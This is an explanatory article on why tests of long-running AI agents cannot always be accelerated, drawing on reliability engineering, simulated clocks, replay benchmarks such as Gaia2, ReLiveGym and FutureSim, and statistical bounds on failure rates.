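# Why tests of long-running AI agents cannot always be sped up: people, markets, services and physical processes that keep their own pace

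## What is an accelerated test, and why would anyone want one for an AI agent?

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses a step, carries it out through software tools such as an email account or a database, reads the result and chooses again. An imaginary example is an agent that buys parts for a small pump manufacturer over 30 days. On the first day it reads the stock list, asks a dozen suppliers for quotations, and then waits for replies. Over the following weeks it compares offers, negotiates, places orders, chases late deliveries and checks invoices against what arrived. It works in short bursts, and the gaps between them end only when a supplier replies.

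Suppose the developer wants to know by tomorrow how this purchasing agent will behave over its month. The developer needs an accelerated test, which aims to show in a short time what would happen over a long period of normal use. The acceleration factor is the time in normal use divided by the test time that represents it, so testing a month of use in a day means a factor of 30. Manufacturers of physical goods have claimed factors of 30 or more for decades, but their methods depend on conditions that an agent may not meet.

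### Soaking, burning in and wearing out

The simplest way to learn how a program behaves over a long run is to run it for that long. In soak testing, software engineers keep a program under a steady load for hours, days or weeks and watch for faults that build up. A classic example is a memory leak. A program that fails to release 2 megabytes every hour, on a machine with 1,000 megabytes to spare, works for almost three weeks and then crashes. A one-hour test cannot show the crash, although a tester who records memory use may notice it rising. Under ordinary load, a soak test has an acceleration factor of 1. Engineers can raise the factor by sending requests faster, which reveals faults that grow with the number of requests sooner, but a leak that depends on elapsed time still takes almost three weeks to crash the program.

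Burn-in weeds out bad units before delivery. Electronics makers picture a product's failure rate over its life as a bathtub-shaped curve, which starts high while units with hidden flaws fail, then stays low and flat, then rises as parts wear out. Kurz, Lewitschnig and Pilz (2014) describe how chip makers put finished chips under raised temperature and voltage for a certain period, so that the early failures happen before the chips are delivered. According to IEEE's topic page *burn in*, excessive burn-in pushes the surviving units towards the wear-out end of the curve. The method is of little use for agents because copies of a program do not vary as chips do, so a flaw in the purchasing agent's software is in every copy.

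Accelerated life testing comes closest to what the agent's developer wants. Engineers use it to estimate how long a sound product will last when they cannot wait to find out. Escobar and Meeker (2006), in *A Review of Accelerated Test Models*, mention a communications satellite whose builders may have only eight months to test components that must then work for 10 or 15 years. Sometimes engineers can just run the product without its usual rests. A certain washing-machine bearing has a median life of 12 years at 8 loads a week. At 112 loads a week the median falls to roughly 10 months, an acceleration factor of 14, provided that the bearing still survives the same number of loads. A computer server already runs day and night. For such products, as ReliaSoft's *Accelerated Life Testing Data Analysis Reference* explains, testers have to apply more stress than normal use would (heat, humidity,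 voltage, vibration) and use the resulting failures to calculate how long the product would last in normal use.

### The arithmetic of heat

When the stress is heat, the calculation usually rests on a rule about the speed of chemical reactions that Svante Arrhenius found in the late 1800s. It gives the acceleration factor as

AF = exp[(Ea/k)(1/T_use − 1/T_test)]

T_use and T_test are the temperatures in use and in the test, in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273.15). Ea is the activation energy, which for a simple reaction is the minimum energy needed to start it, and k is Boltzmann's constant, 8.617 × 10⁻⁵ electronvolts per kelvin. The higher the activation energy, the more a given rise in temperature speeds up the reaction.

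Suppose a chip runs at 55 °C in use and at 125 °C in the test, with an activation energy of 0.7 electronvolts (eV). The temperatures are 328.15 K and 398.15 K, and their reciprocals differ by about 0.000536. Multiplying that difference by Ea/k, which is about 8,123, gives 4.35, and e to the power 4.35 is about 78. So 1,000 hours in the oven are equivalent to about 78,000 hours of use, or almost nine years. For the same conditions, the chip maker Analog Devices gives a factor of 77 in its *Details of Reliability Calculations*. Its factor is only 8 at a test temperature of 85 °C, and 258 at 150 °C.

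The formula is so steeply exponential that small changes in its inputs can change the acceleration factor a lot. Escobar and Meeker give the example of an adhesive-bonded power element for use at 50 °C, which engineers propose to test at 120 °C. Experience with the product put its activation energy between 0.4 and 0.6 eV. The acceleration factor is 12.9 at the low end and 46.4 at the high end, so a 1,000-hour test could represent about a year and a half of service or more than five years, and the test itself may not show which. R. A. Evans, whom Escobar and Meeker quote, thought factors of 10 not unreasonable but wrote that much larger ones "tend to be figments of the imagination and lots of correct but irrelevant arithmetic". A factor of 78 could still be right, but it needs support from physical theory or measurements, not just the formula's output.

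### The condition that makes it valid

This assumes that the stress speeds up the same failure mechanism that ends the product's life in use, and that it adds no new one. The standards body ASTM calls the first assumption crucial to the final estimate.

Accelerated tests of adhesives can give misleading results. Many adhesives react slowly with oxygen at ordinary temperatures. The reaction cuts up the long polymer chains that give the glue its strength, often without any detectable sign, until the material reaches a critical point and the rest degrades rapidly. A tester might heat the glue in an oven to speed this up, but high temperatures often cause reactions that do not happen at the temperatures at which people use the glue. The joint then fails for a reason that would never arise in normal use, and the manufacturer may reject a good adhesive. Choosing a different activation energy cannot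 correct the result, because the formula describes how fast a given reaction goes, and the oven has produced a different reaction.

The mistake can be hard to see in the data. In a study of light-emitting diodes that Escobar and Meeker report, a new failure mode appeared at the harshest test condition, 130 °C and 40 milliamperes. Engineers at first kept those readings in the analysis and got physically impossible estimates of life at normal conditions. If the estimates had been wrong but plausible, the engineers might not have noticed the mistake.

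Leaving out a product's idle time avoids the risks of raising the stress, but it assumes that the product doesn't deteriorate while idle. *Product Accelerated Testing* (2023), the Bureau of Indian Standards' edition of an international standard, gives the example of a snow plough. A plough that works for two hours at a time, four times a month, three months a year, does 240 hours of work in ten years, and a test of about 300 hours covers that with a margin. But ten years contain 87,600 hours, and the plough spends most of them in a shed, where cold makes materials brittle, summer heat ages the plastic and paint, and damp corrodes the metal. The 300-hour test misses the failures these cause. The corrosion also changes how the plough withstands vibration on the road, so the test can misjudge how it performs during working hours too.

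### What fills the agent's month

The time an agent's run takes divides into model computation, tool execution and waiting. Model computation is the time the language model takes to read its input and produce its output, for instance to work out which of four quotations is cheapest including freight. Tool execution is the time that programs on the agent's own side take to do a job for it, such as searching the company's stock database. The rest is waiting, as when the purchasing agent has asked a supplier for a price on 400 shaft seals and has no next step to compute until a clerk there opens the message.

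An external dependency is anything outside the agent and its computer whose response the agent must wait for. It can be a person, a market, an online service, a physical process or an institution. The purchasing agent can run into all of these in one month. The clerk answers email when she gets to it. The agent holds back an order until the price of steel moves, which it may not do. A haulage company's website returns a freight rate within a second or two. A foundry needs days to cast and machine a pump housing. If a supplier disputes a cancelled order, a court may have to rule on it, long after the 30 days are over.

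A tester could avoid most of this by examining a single busy afternoon, but would miss long-run failures, which appear only after an agent has operated for a long time, through accumulated state, repeated dealings or delayed consequences. Accumulated state is whatever the agent carries forward from earlier work. If it writes in its notes on day 2 that a supplier delivers in 5 days when the true figure is 15, it may plan around the wrong number for the rest of the month, and each new plan makes the note look better established. In repeated dealings, the other side can learn how the agent behaves. After three orders, a salesman may notice that the agent always accepts his second offer and raise his first one. Delayed consequences let a mistake go unnoticed. An order placed on day 3 with the wrong thread size may look fine until the box arrives on day 24, by which time the agent may have ordered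 the same part twice more.

Developers have good reason to look for such failures before release. An order commits money and may legally bind the company. Every customer's copy has the flaw, so many companies may be affected in the same month. The failure is also hard to trace afterwards, because weeks separate the cause from the symptom. But a test at normal speed delays the release by 30 days, and checking a repair takes another 30. Three rounds take a quarter. If the developer replaces the underlying language model during that time, it is unclear how far the earlier results still apply.

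### Where the stress would have to go

A chip maker can speed up a test by heating the chip, because the chemistry that would take years to make the chip fail happens inside it and runs faster when hot. In the purchasing agent's month, most of the delay comes from outside the agent, as it waits for the clerk, the foundry and the court. The tester can overload the agent, run it on faster hardware or feed it bad data, but no stress on the agent makes a supplier, a market or a court respond sooner. If this is right, some long-run failures have no accelerated test of the chip maker's kind.

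Stressing the agent can still be useful. Ten times as many orders a day will fill its notes about ten times as fast, so failures from accumulated state may appear early, much as the washing-machine bearing wears out early. But the failures must still come from the same mechanism as in normal use. The Bureau of Indian Standards warns that when events repeat faster than in real use, a software sequence may not finish before the next signal arrives. An agent that receives one supplier's answer while it is still drafting a reply to another may mix the two up, and the tester would then record a failure that seldom happens in an ordinary month. Real suppliers are also more likely to slow down than speed up when they receive ten times as many enquiries.

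The agent is idle between Monday's enquiry and Thursday's reply, and a simulated clock, which the test software can move forward at will, could skip that time if the test had a reply to give the agent. The washing-machine test can skip the hours between loads because the bearing needs nothing from them. The supplier, however, uses the days between Monday and Thursday to check the stock, ask the foundry about the next batch and perhaps sell the seals to someone else, and its answer depends on all of this. The tester can wait for that answer or use a stand-in for the supplier, but then the result is only as reliable as the match between the stand-in's answers and the supplier's.

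The claim probably holds more for some dependencies than for others. If a supplier's ordering system prepares each quotation immediately but holds it until nine the next morning, the delay is only a timer, and a tester with a copy of the system can move it forward without losing anything. The freight website answers so quickly that there is little reason to accelerate it. The clerk is harder, because her old emails may give a fair idea of when she will reply but a much poorer idea of what she will say to an offer nobody has made her before. The court's real ruling does not exist until the judge gives it, so a tester who wants one sooner has to invent it.

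## Which waits can a simulated clock skip?

When the purchasing agent pays a foundry's invoice, the bank may take two working days to move the money. Almost all of that wait is empty time, in which nothing happens that the agent could notice or change, so software can jump over it. A loan officer may also take two working days to answer the agent's request for a larger overdraft, but her answer doesn't exist until she has looked at the accounts and decided. A simulated clock removes only the empty time, so whatever the agent reads after the jump has to come from a known rule, a recording or somebody's guess.

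### How the clock jumps

The usual method is discrete-event simulation, which treats the world as a list of scheduled events in time order, called the event queue, and ignores everything between them. Suppose a tester starts the purchasing agent at 09:00 on a Monday with three events in the queue: a supplier's automatic acknowledgement at 16:10 that day, a quotation at 09:00 on Tuesday, and a delivery notice at 11:30 on Thursday. The run then goes as follows.

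1. The agent reads the stock list, sends an enquiry and calls a "wait" tool, because it has nothing more to do.
2. The software takes the earliest event from the queue, sets the clock to 16:10 and delivers the acknowledgement.
3. The agent reads it and waits again. The clock goes straight to 09:00 on Tuesday, and the quotation arrives.
4. The agent accepts the quotation. This may create a new event, such as an invoice a week later, which the software inserts at the right place in the queue.

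If the model computes for a total of two minutes before the delivery notice, the test has covered 74.5 hours at an acceleration factor of more than 2,000. That factor is genuine for the empty time, but it is not evidence that the supplier would have quoted that price on Tuesday, because the tester typed the price in.

The agent's own thinking takes time too, and a careful test charges for it. Himmelspach, Röhl and Uhrmacher (2003), in *Simulation for Testing Software Agents*, worked out how to do this for an earlier generation of agents. While the agent computes, their simulator converts the time on the tester's real clock (wall-clock time) into simulated time:

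t = t_start + TimeModel(w_now − w_start)

Here t_start is the simulated time at which the agent began to think, w_start and w_now are wall-clock readings, and TimeModel is the tester's chosen conversion from wall-clock time to simulated time. With a one-to-one conversion, 40 seconds of thought that begin at 09:00:00 end at 09:00:40. If a supplier's message is due at 09:00:15, the simulator delivers it after 15 seconds of thought, while the agent is still busy, as it would in reality. A simulator could instead run ahead and undo its steps if the agent acted earlier than expected, but as Himmelspach and colleagues point out, it cannot take back a message already sent to the agent.

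Every clock the agent reads has to jump ahead as well. Himmelspach and colleagues also worked with Autominder, a program that reminds elderly people of their daily activities through a mobile robot. They tested it with a simulated elderly person, caregiver and robot, but Autominder kept reading the computer's real clock, so a one-day test run took a day. They expected a proper evaluation to need at least a month.

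Skipping idle time can also leave out events that are easy to overlook. Suppose the purchasing agent logs in to a supplier's website with a pass that expires after 24 hours by the computer's real clock. A test that simulates the month in an hour ends before the pass expires, so the tester does not find out whether the agent can renew it.

### Charging for thought

The effect of counting an agent's thinking time on the simulated clock depends on how tight the deadlines are. Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026), in *Gaia2*, measured this effect on tasks that last only minutes. Gaia2 is a set of test scenarios from Meta in which an agent works on a simulated smartphone with 12 apps, including email, a calendar and a taxi service. People wrote 800 of the scenarios, and the researchers added 320 altered versions with faulty tools, irrelevant messages or other agents in place of the apps.

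In Gaia2, the agent can wait either for a set period or until the next notification. In both cases the simulated clock jumps from event to event, so a scenario of several hours can run in minutes. Gaia2 pauses the clock while the language model generates its output, then moves it forward by the time generation took. A slow model therefore still uses up more simulated time, but an outage or a usage limit at the company that hosts the model does not distort the timing.

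In one scenario the agent must message several colleagues and, if nobody answers within three minutes, order a taxi. The scoring program accepts timed actions like this from 5 seconds early to 25 seconds late. OpenAI's GPT-5 in its "high" reasoning setting had the best overall score of the models in the study, 42%, but passed none of the time-critical scenarios. When Froger and colleagues set its generation time to zero, it passed 34.4% of them. With the same change, Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet went from 8.1% to 26.7%. Faster models may lose less to thinking time than these two from 2025, but leaving thinking time out of a task with a 30-second window makes the task easier.

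Gaia2 is a poor guide to a month of work, however, because its time-critical scenarios last at most five minutes, a limit Froger and colleagues set to keep scenarios manageable to write and run. Somebody also has to write the replies before the test begins. In one scenario, the agent arranges to view a flat with a friend, who then writes back to suggest another flat or another time. Whoever wrote that message assumed the agent would first do what was expected. Gaia2 normally checks the agent's actions at the end of each turn and stops the run if they differ from the expected ones. An agent that makes the friend some other sensible proposal gets no answer, because nobody wrote one.

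### Weeks of recorded events

Writing a month of events by hand would be laborious, so *ReLiveGym* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) replays recorded events to the agent in their original order. The record contains news articles, minute-by-minute prices from the betting site Polymarket, prices from cryptocurrency exchanges, company filings and Reddit discussions. At any simulated moment, the agent can see only what had appeared by then. All of the material dates from March 2026 or later, after the known training cut-offs of the eight models in the study.

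Four of the eight tasks call for judgement. The agent must warn that a Polymarket price is about to jump, maintain forecasts on 60 questions, notice when events have settled a question, or pick out new Reddit posts that will attract at least 50 comments within a day. The other four are closer to office work: writing a daily digest of popular posts, reporting prices every hour, entering company filings into a fund's web application, and maintaining a cryptocurrency account that trades with borrowed money. The tasks last two weeks to two months.

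Some parts of ReLiveGym are not recordings. Jin and colleagues built the fund's application and the broker's website with help from AI tools, and invented the trades in the account. They also added nine service incidents, modelled on those that exchanges publish on their status pages, to the two weeks of the price report.

ReLiveGym's clock moves only when the agent waits. Jin and colleagues do not count generation time because their agents act only now and then over several weeks. This is harmless for most of the tasks, since an agent with two hours to meet a broker's deadline can easily spare a minute to think. But it may have mattered in one of their logged runs. On 6 March, an agent running GPT-5.6 terra, one of OpenAI's cheaper models, had arranged to wake at 13:40 for the US employment figures. It then predicted a fall in a Polymarket price tied to US interest rates. The fall began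 at 13:41, so the warning counted. The clock had stayed at 13:40 while the model read the news and decided. Under Gaia2's rule, the warning would have come too late if that work had taken more than a minute.

### Skipped days and uneven runs

To decide when to act, agents in ReLiveGym could choose how long to sleep, write a small program that watched for some condition, or follow a timetable that woke them at fixed intervals. On the two tasks that required a web browser, agents that chose their own sleep sometimes skipped whole days without doing useful work. GPT-5.6 terra scored 23 out of 100 on the company filings task when it chose its own sleep, and 83 with the timetable. In one run of the daily digest task, Claude Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, worked normally for a week, slept for three weeks, and then tried to deliver all the missing digests on the last day.

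That agent would have passed a one-week test. Its failure appears only in longer runs, and the simulated clock let testers find it without waiting a month. The replay may exaggerate the damage, though, because the recording has no reader in it. A real reader would probably complain after the first missing digest and wake the agent up.

In other runs, the agent made a poor choice at the start and kept to it. On the task of picking out popular posts, a run with Alibaba's Qwen-3.7-plus that woke every 12 hours scored 5.5, while runs that woke every 6 hours scored 38. Agents that set their own sleep interval on this task often kept the first one they chose, even though they could see within hours how their recommendations had done.

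One simulated month is also a small sample. Jin and colleagues ran each combination of model and waking method three to six times. On each of the eight tasks, among the five strongest models, differences between repeated runs of the same combination accounted for more of the variation in scores than either the model or the waking method. The standard deviation between such runs was 1.6 points out of 100 on the daily digest and 25.8 on the broker account. Some of this variation is luck with single decisions, but some comes from behavior that spoils a whole run, such as sleeping too long or using up the budget before the end.

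With a standard deviation of 25.8 points, a tester needs about 27 runs to bring the standard error of the average down to 5 points. The broker task covers 14 days, so 27 consecutive runs at normal speed would take more than a year. Replay makes that many runs practical, but every run covers the same 14 days, so averaging them reduces only the effect of variation in the agent's own behavior. Every run includes the same two margin calls, in which the broker demands more money. The average may therefore be precise and still be a poor guide to how the agent would handle margin calls in general.

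### When a recording is exact

ReLiveGym rests on the assumption that the world goes on in the same way whatever the agent does. Let w_t be the state of the world on day t, a_t what the agent does that day, and u_t everything else that affects the outcome. Then

w_(t+1) = F(w_t, a_t, u_t)

A recording contains only the one series of states that followed from what people actually did. If a_t does not affect the output of F, any agent would have seen the same states, so the replay is exact except for whatever the recording left out. Otherwise, the replay is valid only for an agent that acts as the recorded people did.

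Suppose a tester replays last spring's emails between the pump manufacturer's human buyer and a supplier of seals, with an agent in the buyer's place. The buyer had offered £4.10 a seal, and the supplier had agreed. The agent offers £3.60 and receives the same reply, which accepts the offer and says the seals will leave on Friday. The software reports no error, and the agent appears to have negotiated very well, although the supplier never saw the lower offer. Mismatches like this also become more likely as the test gets longer. If each of the agent's messages has a 90% chance of being close enough to the buyer's for the old reply to make sense, the chance that the first ten replies all make sense is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. The true figure may well be lower, because a reply that does not fit pushes the agent's next message further from the original.

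*FutureSim* (Goel, Chandak and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by restricting what the agent can do. Its agents read 90 days of recorded news, from January to March 2026, and forecast the outcomes of 330 events. They can only submit or revise a forecast, or end the day and receive the next day's articles. Forecasts go only to the scoring program, so they cannot change the news. Goel and colleagues chose forecasting partly for this reason. They acknowledge that their method does not carry over to decisions that change the environment, because testing those would require an accurate simulation of what would have happened instead.

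FutureSim covers a longer period than any task in ReLiveGym, whose forecasting task is adapted from FutureSim. But FutureSim's clock moves a whole day at a time, so the test cannot show whether an agent reacted within the hour, while ReLiveGym lets the agent wake at any moment. Neither test counts the time the agent spends thinking.

Both tests also have to keep the agent from seeing information from after the simulated date. Goel and colleagues cut off web access and gave the agents an offline archive, because they had found faults in the date filters of online search services. A replay also goes out of date. A model trained on news from early 2026 may have memorized the outcomes, so the tester needs a new recording of later months. Those months have to pass in real time, but the recording can then be used for any number of runs.

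Within its limits, FutureSim did reveal failures that build up over time. The agents sometimes treated explanations and lessons in their own notes as established fact and made overconfident mistakes as a result, much as the purchasing agent might trust its wrong note about delivery times. GPT-5.5, the best of the five models in the main comparison, got 24.8% of the events right after going through the period day by day. It got 31.2% when Goel and colleagues asked it each question separately, one day before the answer was due. With no earlier forecasts to stick to, the model did not show the weakness that appeared in the day-by-day run. In early trials, DeepSeek and Qwen models made forecasts on the first day and then only moved the clock forward until the researchers changed the models' instructions, which resembles the skipped days in ReLiveGym.

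A replay can therefore show failures from state that accumulates in the agent, but not failures from other people's repeated dealings with it. The salesman who raises his first offer learned to do so by dealing with this particular agent, and last year's emails reflect only what he had learned about somebody else. Even a forecast can affect the world if people act on it. When an agent in ReLiveGym recommends a Reddit post, the post gains no readers. If a popular service sent the same recommendation to 100,000 people, it would help make the post popular, and the recorded number of comments would no longer apply.

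Other researchers have run their agents in real time. In *Emergence World*, Akkil, Kokku and colleagues (2026) connected groups of agents to New York's current weather, news services and the internet, and ran them for 15 days. A run that uses live weather cannot be sped up, but the weather does not react to software, so a recording of the weather from those 15 days would work just as well in later, faster runs. The platform lets a tester switch the live feeds off to make a run repeatable. Internet access is harder to record, because the tester would have to know in advance which pages the agents would request.

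### Sorting the waits

A simulated clock can skip a wait if the dependency does not react to the agent, or if its reaction is understood well enough to compute. If the dependency does not react, the test can replay a recording. If it reacts by known rules, the software can compute the response when the clock jumps. If it reacts and nobody knows the rules well enough, the software cannot produce a reliable response. Dependencies of the same kind can differ in this respect as much as dependencies of different kinds.

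| Dependency | Does it react to the agent? | Is its response known well enough to compute? | A wait the clock can skip | A wait it cannot skip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Yes, and they remember earlier dealings | Rarely | The days until a clerk returns from leave, when her automatic reply gives the date | Her answer to an unusual offer |
| Markets | Hardly at all to a small order, noticeably to a large one | Past prices are on record, but nobody can compute future ones | A past month of steel prices that the agent only reads | The price after the agent's own very large order |
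| Online services | Yes, usually by fixed rules | Yes, if the tester has a copy of the software and its data | A one-hour lock-out after too many failed logins | The offer of a delivery slot that depends on what other customers book in the meantime |
| Physical processes | Only to what the agent sets or orders | Yes, for well-understood processes | The cooling of a casting of familiar size and alloy | The result of a first casting in a new alloy, which may crack |
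| Institutions | Yes, to what the agent files or requests | Timetables yes, judgements no | A payment's fixed two-day settlement period | A bank officer's decision on an overdraft |

Even the waits in the "can skip" column have exceptions. A bank occasionally stops a payment to check for fraud, but if the simulation delivers every payment after two days, the agent never has to deal with a blocked one. The tester can add such events at the rate they occur in real records, much as ReLiveGym adds incidents to its price feeds, but this works only for exceptions somebody has thought of.

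To skip the waits in the last column, a tester needs a stand-in, such as generated replies in place of a service's real ones, a simulated clerk, or a model of how a large order moves the price. The stand-in also has to get the delay right, because the agent can act during it. A good buyer would leave the loan officer alone after two days without an answer but call her after ten, and the call might speed up the decision or annoy her. If the event queue contains only her answer, scheduled for day 12, the agent gets the same result whether or not it calls.

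## Do faster models, more copies or a late start get round the waits that remain?

Suppose the tester of the purchasing agent waits for real suppliers to answer instead of using stand-ins. A simulated clock skips the time when nothing happens. To shorten the remaining time, the tester can use a faster model, run many copies of the agent in parallel, or start the test late in the month.

### How far a faster model helps

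Imagine that the agent's 30 days, or 720 hours, contain 6 hours of computation, 144 hours of waiting for suppliers' real replies, and 570 hours of waits that a simulated clock can skip, such as bank transfers and fixed delivery times. The acceleration factor is then

AF = T / (R + X/a)

T is the length of the run in normal use, R is the waiting time that must stay real, X is the computation time, and a is how many times faster the computation runs in the test. The skippable hours count towards T but take no time in the test, so they drop out of the denominator. Waits that overlap count only once in R. If the agent sends enquiries to a dozen suppliers on the same morning and each takes two days to reply, they add 48 hours to R, not 576.

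| What the tester does (illustrative hours) | Length of the test | Acceleration factor |
|---|---|---|
| Makes computation ten times faster, skips nothing | 714.6 hours | 1.01 |
| Skips the empty waits | 150 hours | 4.8 |
| Skips them and makes computation ten times faster | 144.6 hours | 4.98 |
| Skips them and simulates all the suppliers | 6 hours | 120 |
| Does all three | 36 minutes | 1,200 |

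As the model gets faster, the speed-up factor approaches T/R, which is 5 here. Skipping the empty waits already gives 4.8, so even an infinitely fast model would add only about 4%. Computer engineers call this limit Amdahl's law, after Amdahl (1967), *Validity of the Single Processor Approach to Achieving Large Scale Computing Capabilities*. University lecture notes titled *Moore's Law* give the limit as 1/(1 − P), where P is the share of a program that extra processors can speed up. With the empty waits skipped, computation takes 6 of the 150 hours, so P is 0.04 and the limit is about 1.04.

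The developer wanted an answer by tomorrow, so the test has to run 30 times faster and finish in 24 hours. Computation takes 6 of those hours, which leaves 18 for waiting on real suppliers. Waiting for all their replies would take 144 hours, so simulated suppliers have to replace at least 126 hours of it.

Even the factor of 5 is optimistic, because skipping time in a test doesn't change the date for a real supplier. Suppose the software skips a ten-day delivery on 10 March. With its clock now reading 20 March, the agent may write to complain about a missing box, but the supplier's clerk will read the message on 10 March, before the box has left. The tester can skip time safely only where no real supplier will later notice the missing days.

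The speedup also has to come from running the same model on faster hardware. A smaller, faster model would make different decisions, so the test result would apply only to that model.

### Many copies for a short time

The tester could instead run 1,000 copies of the agent at once for ten hours, for a total of 10,000 hours of operation. Ten copies would need 1,000 hours, or about six weeks, to reach the same total. Whether the two tests are equally good depends on the hazard rate, roughly the chance that a copy that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next hour.

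Engineers often describe a changing hazard with the Weibull distribution, in which the chance that a copy fails within t hours is

F(t) = 1 − exp[−(t/s)^k]

The scale s is the time by which about 63% of copies have failed. The hazard falls over time if the shape k is below 1, stays constant if k is 1, and rises if k is above 1. The expected number of failures is F(t) times the number of copies. With an illustrative scale of 1,000 hours, the two tests compare as follows.

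| Shape | Hazard over time | 1,000 copies for 10 hours | 10 copies for 1,000 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Falls | 95 failures | 6.3 failures |
| 1 | Constant | 10 failures | 6.3 failures |
| 3 | Rises | 0.001 failures | 6.3 failures |

With a constant hazard, the two tests produce similar numbers of failures. The long test produces fewer only because the tester doesn't restart copies that fail, so their remaining hours go unused. With shape 3, the hazard at hour 1,000 is 10,000 times the hazard at hour 10, and the short test will almost certainly show no failures. To expect 6.3 failures in ten hours, the tester would need 6.3 million copies.

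Running more copies therefore helps to find rare failures that can happen at any hour, such as misreading one quotation in 5,000, but not failures that take a long time to develop. Some of these cannot appear early. If the box with the wrong thread size arrives on day 24, a ten-day test will miss it however many copies are running.

### Does an agent's hazard rise or fall?

The available evidence comes from METR, a research organization that tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths, measured by the time a skilled person needs. Ord (2025) proposed in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that the hazard, an agent's chance of failing at each moment if it has not failed already, is constant. An agent that completes half of all one-hour tasks would then complete a quarter of two-hour tasks. One reason he gave is that a long task is a series of steps, any of which can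 end the attempt. If the hazard were constant, many short runs would be a better test than a few long ones. Ord gave up this hypothesis in February 2026 in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, after Weibull fits for leading models had produced shape parameters of about 0.6 to 0.9. A shape parameter below 1 means that the hazard falls as the task goes on.

But according to *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026), a curve of success against task length can't show whether the hazard, the agent's chance of failing in each hour, changes during a task. Suppose that half of all tasks are hard, with a constant 50% chance of failure in each hour, and the other half are easy, with a constant 1% chance. Over the first hour of task length, the average success rate drops by 25.5%. Between four hours and five it drops by only 4%, because the agent has already failed nearly all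 the hard tasks. The hazard appears to fall although it is constant in every task. The same curve could also come from tasks whose hazard rises.

Zhao's remedy is to run each task more than once. In his model, the chance of success at a task of length t is exp[−Z(t/s)^k], where Z is the task's difficulty. The chance that two independent runs both succeed is the square of this, which equals the chance of one success at a task 2^(1/k) times as long. If the hazard is constant (k = 1), the task is twice as long, but if k = 3, it is only 1.26 times as long. Plotting the chances of one success and of two successes against task length, and comparing the curves, therefore gives an estimate of k.

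Zhao found no model whose 95% interval indicated a falling hazard in METR's published runs. For the five strongest models in the earlier of METR's two data releases, runs started at different times indicated a rising hazard. In the later release, this held for three of the five models he could check this way, and for none of ten when he used all pairs of runs but only tasks that people had been timed on. The estimates also depend on assumptions that can't be verified from the data, for instance that hard tasks are equally common at every length.

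Even a shape above 1 could mean either that errors compound as the agent works or that long tasks are harder for agents than expected from the time humans take. Researchers would have to observe the same task at several lengths to tell which. METR's human hours are also a poor measure of a month in which the agent mostly waits, so the shape for the purchasing agent is unknown. Its tester would need some full-length runs to estimate it.

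### What a clean result proves

Suppose that n independent copies complete a run and none of them fails. If each has a chance p of failing, a clean result has probability (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still plausible at the 95% level is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 runs without a failure, the failure rate could still be about 1%.

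Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to safety tests of language models. AdvBench is a widely used set of 520 prompts meant to draw out harmful answers. A model that gives none on the test may still give harmful answers to up to 0.57% of such prompts. A model with a true rate of one in 1,000 would pass all 520 prompts 59% of the time.

The bound applies only to runs no longer than those in the test. If 1,000 copies run for ten hours without failing, the failure rate for a ten-hour run is below about 0.3%. In the illustration with shape 3, no copy would fail in that test 99.9% of the time, although 63% of the copies would fail within 1,000 hours.

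Many actions can also count as a single run. When a red-teamer (a person who tries to provoke bad behavior) sends a hundred probes and bases each on the last answer, Kaur counts one trial. By the same reasoning, a month in which the purchasing agent writes 400 emails is one trial. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) makes a related point about developers' published results. Its audit includes an OpenAI result from repeated attempts at a single task, and it warns that a 0% reported without a count may not even mean zero failures.

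Copies of an agent that deals with real people are hard to keep independent. Three hundred copies with a dozen suppliers each need 3,600 firms willing to quote to a buyer that may not want the parts. If the copies share suppliers, one clerk gets hundreds of similar enquiries and may stop answering, and some copies may buy the stock that others are asking about. Their results also tend to agree, so each one adds less information. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of copies in a group and ρ is the correlation between their results. With groups of 25 and a correlation of 0.1, the divisor is 3.4, so the 300 runs count as about 88 independent ones and the bound rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%.

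Testers can learn more from a given number of runs if they know where failures are likely. By the rule of three, it would take 300,000 clean runs to show five-nines (99.999%) reliability. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' errors on templates of school mathematics problems cluster on a small subset of inputs, so testers can concentrate on those. With an agent, though, testers first have to find out which suppliers and orders cause trouble.

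*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) covers kinds of failure that the tester has not yet seen. Its method is related to the Good–Turing estimator, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of runs. If 300 runs produce six kinds of failure once each, about 2% of further runs should produce a new kind. Like the rule of three, the estimate applies only to further runs of the same length.

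### When failures must be extremely rare

By the early 1990s, engineers working on aircraft software had found that running more copies could not always make a test short enough. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years on average before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years, and one failure is too few for a good estimate of the failure rate.

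Butler and Finelli found an exception for slow systems that can be tested quickly. If a system receives one input a month and a tester can try an input in a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing are enough to meet the same target. An agent that handles a few messages a day fits this exception only if the tester has the inputs ready. If each message is a supplier's reply to the agent's previous one, each input takes days again. Somebody also has to check each answer, which Butler and Finelli note often takes longer than running the program.

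Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, worked out what a period without failure says about the future. For an observer with no prior knowledge of the software, and with a constant failure rate, the chance that software which has run for t₀ hours without failing will run for another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After one clean month, the purchasing agent has an even chance of a second and a one-in-twelve chance of eleven more. An observer with good reasons to trust the software can be more confident, but that confidence comes mostly from those reasons rather than from the clean month.

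Repairing faults as they appear brings diminishing returns, because the frequent ones show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running. They also explain that testers can't make software fail sooner by adding stress, as chip makers do with heat, because software usually fails from a particular combination of events rather than too much of some identifiable stress.

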